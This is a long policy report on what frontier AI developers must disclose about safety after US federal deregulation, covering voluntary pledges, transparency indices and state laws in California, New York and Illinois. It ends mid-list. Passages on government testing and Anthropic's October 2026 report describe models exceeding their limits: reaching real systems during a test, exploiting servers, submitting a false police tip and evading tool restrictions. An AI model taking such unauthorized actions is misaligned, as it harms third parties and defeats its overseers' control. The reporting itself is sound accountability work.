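# What AI Companies Must Still Disclose About Safety When Governments Deregulate

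## What was withdrawn, and how to tell whether a disclosure was compelled

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most powerful general AI models, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They hold most of the evidence on how dangerous those models are. They test models before release, and their logs record when a customer tries to use a model for a cyberattack or when a model does something nobody asked it to do. They also use new models internally to write code and run experiments before release, and a model that is never released may leave no public trace. Outside researchers can test a released model through its ordinary interface, but they usually cannot see how it behaves with its safeguards off, which tests the company ran but did not publish, or who argued against the launch.

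Safety-relevant information is information that bears on whether a model can cause serious harm: test results, incidents, known weaknesses, and safeguards adopted or dropped. Companies publish some of it voluntarily, mostly in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and report its abilities, tests and safeguards. Each company chooses what its system cards include. Governments can require more by writing rules for AI developers, and the US federal government briefly did so before withdrawing its rules. State laws, securities law, purchasing conditions, insurance, lawsuits and official investigations can still lead to disclosure. Several of these have other purposes, such as protecting shareholders or compensating injured people, and they lead companies to disclose safety-relevant information only when it serves those purposes.

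### The federal reporting duty

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. An executive order instructs federal agencies and can bind private companies only if an existing law allows it. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand reports and records from industry to judge whether the country can supply its own defense. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to. The term meant a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks included helping non-experts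 make biological weapons and evading human control. A model met the definition even if its public version had safeguards.

Until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. Developers had to describe the training they were doing or planning, how they protected it from attackers, and who held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and what they had done in response. Until official guidance on such tests was issued, the reports had to cover any that the company had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on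 using software to influence real or virtual events, and on a model's ability to copy itself.

On January 26, 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. That September it proposed to turn the survey into a standing rule. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), a company would notify the department every quarter if it was training a model above the threshold or planned to within six months. Officials would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would have to keep confirming that it had stopped for seven more quarters. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It also estimated that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the 10^26 threshold, so the rule would have applied mainly to the next generation of models.

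The department justified all this on defense grounds. It said makers of aircraft, radar and security software were building AI into their products, so officials needed to know how reliable the underlying models were, how well they resisted attack, and what dangerous abilities their developers had found in them. Some Republicans in Congress called this a flawed use of the Defense Production Act, according to Robusto's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*.

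Companies did report under this duty. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) says that companies had notified the department of red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters, but it gives no names, numbers or findings. The Defense Production Act forbids publishing such reports unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defense. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reports contained anything the government didn't already know.

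Biden left office without making the rule final. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, with Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A general freeze on pending regulations also stopped the proposed rule. The duty to submit safety-test results ended that day, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It was easy to end because it rested on a president's instruction. A final rule would have taken longer to undo, since an agency normally has to propose a repeal and take comments, and only Congress could have repealed a statute.

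### The retreat and its limits

The federal government withdrew in stages, and from the spring of 2026 it began to come back.

- January 23, 2025: Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or revoke whatever did not serve American dominance in AI. The AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside Commerce, survived because it rested on older powers of the department.
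- July 2025: the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to keep AI funding away from states with "burdensome" AI rules, as Simon, Levi and colleagues recount in *White House Launches National Framework Seeking To Preempt State AI Regulation*.
- December 2025: by this point attempts in Congress to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws had failed, as James (2025) notes in *The Federal AI Preemption Push*, and on December 11 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge those laws by other means.
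- May 2026: the institute, under its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. It had already renegotiated earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government examine certain new models for 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that it places no formal obligation on developers and does not mention the national disclosure standard that the administration had proposed to explore six months earlier.
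- June 12, 2026: Commerce used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later it exempted some trusted partners, for Mythos 5 only.
- November 2026: Democrats won control of the next Congress, which sits from January 2027. They are preparing a large number of AI bills, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

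The European Union also postponed some duties under its AI Act, mainly those on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, but the duties on developers of general-purpose models stayed in force.

The Commerce Department's June 2026 export directive was the most forceful federal act of the period, and it compelled Anthropic to withdraw a product without compelling a disclosure. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the two models off for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that the company called the directive a misunderstanding. Citing press reports, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the episode to another US company, which had warned officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and reach their full hacking abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to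 the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not publish its order, and the public learned about the suspected weakness from journalists and from what Anthropic chose to announce.

### Six questions

Mechanisms as different as a share offering and a lawsuit are hard to compare directly, so it helps to ask the same six questions about each. The questions are below, with the answers for the duty that Trump revoked.

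| Question | Answer under Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|
| Who can demand the information? | The Commerce Department |
| What triggers the demand? | Training a model above 10^26 operations, or planning to; holding a very large computing cluster |
| What must the company say? | Training plans, security measures, red-team results and the response to them |
| Who sees it? | Federal officials |
| Does it come before or after harm? | Before |
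| What happens to a company that lies or stays silent? | Willful refusal is a crime under the Defense Production Act, with a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both; lying to a federal agency is a separate crime |

This duty was strong on timing and content because it covered models that did not yet exist and required the test results themselves. The fourth row shows its weakness for anyone outside government.

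Researchers, journalists, competitors and the people at risk can check a public disclosure against what they know. A confidential disclosure goes to an agency, an insurer, a buyer or the parties to a lawsuit. Confidentiality can be reasonable, because a detailed account of how testers bypassed a model's safeguards is useful to attackers, and a company may be more candid with a recipient who cannot share the information. But outsiders then have to trust that the recipient understood the disclosure and acted on it.

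Federal oversight has tended toward confidentiality under both presidents. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements Anthropic and OpenAI first signed with the government in 2024 did not provide for public transparency about testing and left out other frontier developers. The voluntary testing framework that the White House finalized in August 2026 was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). So when Trump ended the reporting duty, officials lost access to information that the public had never been able to read.

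A hypothetical case illustrates how much the reader matters. A developer called Alder tests a new model and finds that it guides a person with no hacking experience into a water utility's control software in 12 of 40 attempts. Engineers add a filter, the figure falls to 3 in 40, and Alder launches the model.

For a regulator with a transparency law, Alder might publish a paragraph saying it tested for cyber misuse and added safeguards, without giving figures. An investor reads Alder's S-1, the registration document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, and finds a warning that misuse of the models could hurt the business. Alder has to include the test result itself only if it is material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would weigh it. An insurer asks Alder outright whether its models have helped testers attack infrastructure,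 and Alder gives both figures because it could lose the policy over a false answer. The insurer then raises the premium without telling anyone why.

Two years later, someone uses the model to shut down a utility, and the town sues. In discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath, the town's lawyers obtain the full test log and an email in which an engineer asked for another month. A protective order, which is a court order to keep such material confidential, bars them from showing it to anyone outside the case. In this case, the fullest account reaches very few people, and only after the damage. But a judge can unseal the file, and a legislature can require companies to disclose the test numbers.

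### When a disclosure counts as compelled

A compelled disclosure is information that a company released because a rule, contract or court required it, and that the company would probably not have released otherwise. Readers can check the requirement by reading the rule, but they can only infer what the company would have done without it. Most claims that a disclosure law succeeded are weak on this second point. Frontier developers were publishing system cards before any US law required them, so if a company now files a similar document under a statute, the statute may not have changed what the company discloses.

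The most useful evidence that a disclosure was compelled is a change in a company's behavior when a legal duty begins or ends, especially if companies the duty doesn't cover do not change at the same time. Companies also have little reason to volunteer a failed test or a dropped safeguard, so finding such facts in a required filing is stronger evidence than finding more assurances. A company that goes to court to withhold a document would presumably not have published it voluntarily. None of this evidence is conclusive, because companies anticipate laws. A developer that expects a duty next year may start publishing now, and a simple before-and-after comparison would then miss the law's effect.

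It is hard to tell whether the 2024 reports fully meet the definition of a compelled disclosure. Commerce required them, so they meet the legal half. But sixteen leading AI companies had already made voluntary commitments on matters such as security testing and information sharing, as Robusto notes, so they might have shown officials their red-team results anyway. Their plans for future training runs and the locations of their computing clusters are more likely to meet the full definition, since companies have every reason to keep such commercial secrets.

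The revocation should have shown whether the disclosures were compelled. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House science official, told IAPP at the time that the country was in a "live experiment" on the industry's claim that it could adopt good governance voluntarily. But for the reports to Commerce, nobody outside government can see the result, because companies' answers were secret while the duty lasted and there is no public record of any they have volunteered since. On that evidence, the 2024 red-team results were required disclosures, but it is unknown whether they were compelled.

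## What companies disclose when nothing obliges them

When President Trump ended the federal reporting duty in January 2025, he left in place the public promises that many of the companies had made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Neither set of promises carries a penalty. What companies have published under them is therefore the best available guide to what they would disclose without a law, and to how much a law adds. The guide is more reliable for the years before 2026, because the EU's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025 and California's disclosure law took effect in January 2026. A company that publishes a safety document now may be doing it to satisfy a regulator.

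### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Most of the eight commitments concern conduct, such as red-teaming models, guarding their weights and watermarking AI-made images. In the two that concern disclosure, companies promised to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to publish a report on every significant new model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), each report was to cover the model's capabilities, its limitations, its suitable and unsuitable uses, and the safety evaluations the company had run.

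The wording gave companies considerable discretion. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version only to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Companies could also leave out tests of dangerous abilities if they thought publishing them would be irresponsible. Some commitments called for outside oversight, but PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement that they did not specify who would do the auditing.

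In May 2024 the UK government and South Korea announced a further agreement with 16 companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, and to be publicly transparent about their approach to safety. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, those that had not yet published a safety framework would do so before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, so the new promise changed little for them.

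A frontier AI framework is a company's plan for finding and managing catastrophic risks, including how dangerous a model would have to be before the company added safeguards or held it back. Readers need test results to tell whether a particular model has reached that point, and companies publish those in system cards, if at all.

### Did companies keep the White House promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scores all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each copied word for word from the text of the eight commitments. It counts only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

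The average company earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell them, but even OpenAI earned no point for reporting limitations. Eleven companies earned no points for disclosing how they protect model weights, and the average for that commitment was 17%. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but half the companies also scored zero on rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and a reward program can't work unless outsiders know about it. The highest average was 92% for watermarking, partly because companies that make no images or audio received the points automatically.

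A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company kept its promise. The company may have broken it, or kept it without telling anyone. Except for the model reports, the signatories never promised to publish proof, so the scores are an unreliable measure of how the companies behaved. They measure disclosure better, because a safety report is of little use to other people if a determined research team can't find it.

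The study can't establish whether the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices were already closer to the commitments. They recommend that companies making such promises in future publish a report after six months, partly to clarify what they did differently as a result.

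### Transparency since then

The longest-running measure is an index that a team based largely at Stanford has published three times. It scores developers on 100 indicators of openness about how they build, test and distribute their main models.

| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Material already public |
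| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports that companies wrote for the index |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Company reports for seven; the team's own search for six |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest result as a reversal of earlier progress. Some of the fall comes from changes in how the index was measured. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team replaced many indicators in 2025, made several indicators harder to satisfy, and added companies that scored badly, such as xAI with 14. Stricter scoring could easily explain Anthropic's drop of five points and Google's of six, but OpenAI's drop of 14 and Meta's of 29 are harder to explain that way. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. For example, AI21 Labs, a smaller developer, gave figures for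 its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld them in 2025.

The jump in 2024 came when the team asked companies to fill in a standard report instead of scoring whatever was already on their websites. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. They did so without a legal requirement, because an outsider asked specific questions and was going to publish the answers or the lack of them. This did not always work, and in 2025 the team had to gather the information itself for some companies, including Anthropic and xAI.

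Many of the 100 indicators have little to do with risk. On those that do, Wan and colleagues found that companies usually report some tests of their models' risks, but seldom describe the methods well enough for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a model's score comes from memorized answers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. The researchers guess that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing ranking but gain little from an excellent one.

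The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety more directly. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, under 37 indicators, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on the American school scale. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The institute's views affect what it measures. For example, companies get credit under one indicator for endorsing a statement the institute organized in 2025 against building superintelligence. The experts also weighted the indicators as they saw fit, so small differences between grades mean little.

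Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got their best grade of the six areas for information sharing, with a B+ for Anthropic and a B- for the other two. All three did much worse on their plans for controlling far more capable systems. A company can evidently be fairly open about safety measures that the reviewers considered inadequate.

The reviewers' sharpest criticism was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Anthropic replaced its pledge with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors were doing. A benefit of voluntary publication is that outsiders could spot these changes by comparing the companies' old and new frameworks, but publication did not make the companies keep their pledges.

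Meanwhile, the same companies and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. This is roughly what one would expect if the coming laws influenced what companies wrote down and competition influenced what they were willing to promise. But the index can't separate the two influences, and companies might have expanded their frameworks anyway as their models became more dangerous.

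### Late and missing system cards

A system card is most useful on the day a model is released, when customers and outside testers are deciding how far to trust it, but annual scores do not show when it was published. In 2025, before any US law required one, three large developers released important models without a system card.

- Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users on March 25 and published a short model card, its name for a system card, about three weeks later. It had described the release as experimental.
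- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and published no system card for it. The company's explanation was that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.
- xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, presenting it as the most capable model in the world, and published a model card on August 20, six weeks later.

Google and OpenAI had both promised the White House a public report on each significant new model. Both could argue that they had kept to the wording, because an experimental release might not count as a full one and the promise did not cover models behind the frontier. xAI had signed only the Seoul commitments, not the White House ones. The companies were the only judges of these arguments. In an open letter in August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises. The company disagreed, and no official had the power to decide who was right.

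### What government testers see

Governments can also ask to test a model themselves. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release under agreements with five developers. This gives officials access to the models, which the reporting duty that Trump revoked did not, since it gave them the companies' own test results. But the arrangement is weaker than that duty because a company can decline to take part.

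The first two agreements, from 2024, neither required nor ruled out telling the public about the testing. In late 2024 the US institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. Officials and companies therefore choose each time whether to publish, and a reader who sees no report can't tell whether a test went well, went badly or never took place.

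The voluntary framework that the White House finalized in August 2026 is even harder to assess. The government had not published it as of September 10, so outsiders could not check what the government had asked companies to hand over or what it had learned.

British practice has been more open. On August 4, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published an account of an incident in its own testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the exercise, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and deliberately left it connected to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. The institute's report was awkward for both Anthropic and the institute,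 which no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. Anthropic published its own detailed analysis 11 weeks after the institute's report.

Voluntary access can lead to public disclosure when the tester is willing to publish, but getting access can be slow. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, four developers agreed at a British summit in 2023 to open their models for testing before release, but Politico reported the following April that three had not yet done so.

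### Anthropic's October 2026 report

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the actions into four groups: exploiting basic software flaws to run commands on servers, submitting sensitive forms that Claude should have left alone, getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to escape the limits on one of Claude's own tools. Anthropic presented the report as part of an effort to publish more often about its models' behavior, beyond its system cards and regular risk reports.

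In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a false tip, writing as someone who might have seen a person near the scene. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives a timeline that comes mainly from the police. Claude submitted the tip on July 18. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28, told the police on October 7 and published its report on October 9. Anthropic's own note says it contacted the police on October 8. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable."

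Most of that delay came before Anthropic discovered the incident. A rule requiring companies to report incidents promptly after discovery could have informed the police at most nine days sooner. Anthropic would have had to monitor its models more closely to shorten the other 72 days.

An earlier case, from January, went unnoticed for longer. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, but the search missed some transcripts. The company found the gap in August, and then the January incident, while gathering material to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The arrangement with an outside reviewer had thus exposed an omission in Anthropic's own account before the reviewer saw the files. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity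 incidents* (2026) describes these events and a later search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic did not name the organizations in its October report. It said that some had asked not to be named and that it did not want to expose weaknesses in their systems, and it limited the detail about each case for the same reasons. It also briefed the White House and notified every agency involved. The Philadelphia police then issued a statement that named the website. After Anthropic had notified so many agencies, the story might well have come out without a report, so publishing one was perhaps a little less voluntary than it looks.

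Other companies have disclosed similar events. In September 2026, after its agents had broken into systems at the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI released six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behavior, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Google's Gemini model got into the websites of three real companies by guessing during a security test in May, and Google disclosed this only when the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to The Verge, as cited in *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), a post on the AI incident site Bot Mutiny. The same post quotes Conrad Stosz, a former head of the federal testing center, who found it encouraging that Anthropic had come forward voluntarily but said the case showed the need for independent verification.

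The federal government reacted on the day Anthropic published. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, reported that the incidents had led the administration to impose a reporting requirement on AI companies. By disclosing the incidents, Anthropic helped bring back the kind of requirement that the same administration had abolished 21 months earlier.

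On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The Next Web (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that signatories would accept outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents. The promise to share alerts is more specific than the general promise to share information that companies made in 2023. But the Call sets no deadline for reporting, so a company that took months to report an incident would not clearly be breaking it.

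### The case for leaving disclosure voluntary

The argument for relying on promises like these is reasonable. Wang and colleagues list some advantages: companies can try different approaches, aim at something other than minimizing legal risk, and follow one practice across countries with different laws. Supporters also expect voluntary disclosure to be faster than legislation, more detailed and more candid, because companies are not writing for a regulator or a hostile lawyer.

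Voluntary disclosure has sometimes been quick and sometimes slow. The first seven companies signed the White House's voluntary commitments three months before President Biden signed his executive order and more than two years before California's law took effect. Anthropic published the Philadelphia case 11 days after discovering it, while Google took about four months with the Gemini incident. xAI took six weeks to produce a document that it could have finished before the launch.

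The strongest point in favor of voluntary disclosure is its detail. Anthropic reported how many transcripts it had searched and explained why its first search had failed, and it is hard to imagine a statute requiring either. OpenAI also made an unflattering disclosure in connection with the Future of Life Institute's index, saying that outside testing of its model had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. No other company in the index disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use.

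The argument about liability seems weaker. Companies have no immunity for voluntary statements. An injured person's lawyer can quote a blog post as easily as a government filing, and a state attorney general can treat a false safety promise as deception. If protection from lawsuits makes companies speak more freely, a legislature can include it in a mandatory scheme too, by keeping reports confidential or barring their use in court. A competitor that saw Anthropic receive a public rebuke and a new federal requirement within a day might also conclude that saying less is safer.

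Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered the institute's 2026 survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered every earlier survey. Three of these four received failing grades, partly because reviewers had less information to credit. Even so, voluntary disclosure provides the least information about the companies that outsiders have most reason to ask about.

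Supporters may reply that pressure from peers and the public will eventually get the laggards to catch up. The chemical industry's experience tests that idea. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American industry's trade association set up Responsible Care, a program whose members pledged to follow common codes on safety and pollution. The association had strong reasons to make the program work, because one company's accident damaged the reputation of all, but the program had no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

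King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, from 1987 to 1996, allowing for differences in size and type of production. They found no sign that joining made companies improve faster. If anything, members improved more slowly than non-members. The study measured emissions rather than disclosure, and a few closely watched AI developers may care more about their reputations than hundreds of chemical companies did. But it has a comparison group and a measure of results that did not depend on the program's own reports, both of which the work on AI promises lacks.

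King and Lenox had that measure because Congress passed a law in 1986 requiring industrial plants to report their toxic releases, and the government published the figures. Researchers who study frontier developers have no similar data. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true.

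## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that makes some of these voluntary practices compulsory. California legislators wrote in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, that they acted because not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public, although the major ones already published safety frameworks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

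Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2024 and convened a group of experts to propose an alternative. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53, which draws on the group's report, "much narrower" than the vetoed bill and "very light-touch." Before passing it, legislators narrowed it further by dropping a plan for outside audits starting in 2030.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) replaced the original act with one that closely follows California's. The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027. Some guides still describe the old one. For instance, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety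 Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues) lists a $100 million minimum in computing costs for New York, which the amended act does not contain.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Capitol News Illinois quoted him saying that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation."

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, and only the framework and audit requirements start later, on January 1, 2028. Law firm summaries are less clear about which duties start in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives that date for the framework and the audit, but one sentence seems to apply it to transparency reports and incident reports too. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* mentions only "certain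 obligations" that start in 2028.

### Which companies and which risks

All three laws apply to frontier developers, which they define as those that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later rounds of training. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's universities.

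The laws address catastrophic risk, which they define in nearly identical words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision; or a model that escapes the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover a chatbot that gives one person dangerous medical advice or a model that many employers use to reject job applicants unfairly.

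| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Frontier AI framework (large developers) | Published on company's website | Published on company's website | Published on company's website |
| Transparency report (all; more detail from large developers) | By the day of release | By the day of release | By the day of release; risk summaries machine-readable |
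| Summaries of risk from internal use (large developers) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incident (all) | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Incident with imminent danger to life (all) | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Ownership statement (large developers) | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
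| Independent audit (large developers) | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty (large developers) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### How a company's plan becomes a legal duty

A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous enough to pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects model weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

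The laws let each company set its own danger threshold and choose its own safeguards, but make it liable if it doesn't follow them. Suppose a company's framework promises that an outside laboratory will test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and the company skips the test to meet a launch date. In 2024 this would have been only a broken promise. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue the company for failing to follow its framework. If the company also announces that the test took place, it has probably committed a second violation, because the law also bans materially false statements about compliance.

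A weakness of this design is that a company can lower its risk of breaking its promises by promising less. New York tried to limit vagueness by requiring companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California and Illinois require only a description of the company's approach. A company can also weaken its framework at any time, as several developers did with their pledges to pause. It has to justify the change, but no one has to approve the justification. Because the company has 30 days after the change to disclose it, it could apparently relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed version and tell the public a few weeks later.

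Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the general approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. Because AI changes so fast, they argue, detailed rules might lock in bad policies, so it makes sense to let companies design their own practices, require them to disclose the evidence, and have the government check it. California's law is much weaker on checking than on disclosure, because it gives no agency the power to inspect a company or demand its test logs. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough."

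New York's regulator has more discretion. The RAISE Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider requiring more reports or publications, such as further information after an incident. When the office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, Governor Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). That would probably take a new law, because a kill switch is a safeguard rather than a disclosure.

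### Transparency reports

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The basic report consists of seven items: the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. (Training data is the subject of a separate California law, AB 2013.)

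Large developers must add summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took to follow the framework. A system card containing all this meets the requirement. Because the laws require only summaries, a company can report that a model stayed below a danger threshold without publishing the scores or the test questions. Only Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which should make companies easier to compare.

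The deadline is the clearest improvement on the voluntary promises. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, and there is no exception for releases that a company labels experimental, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A six-week delay like xAI's with Grok 4 would also be a violation for any model above the threshold. OpenAI argued in 2025 that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Under these laws, that would depend on how much computing went into training it, which is a better test than the company's opinion, although companies often keep the figure secret.

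Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, and neither does using it inside the company. A developer could therefore run a powerful model internally for a year without publishing a transparency report on it.

### Reports that only officials see

The laws require a large developer to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services in California, the new office in New York, and the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security in Illinois. Because the duty covers "any assessment," a company whose framework rarely calls for one will have little to send.

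Critical safety incidents also go to officials, and here smaller frontier developers have to report too. The laws define four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
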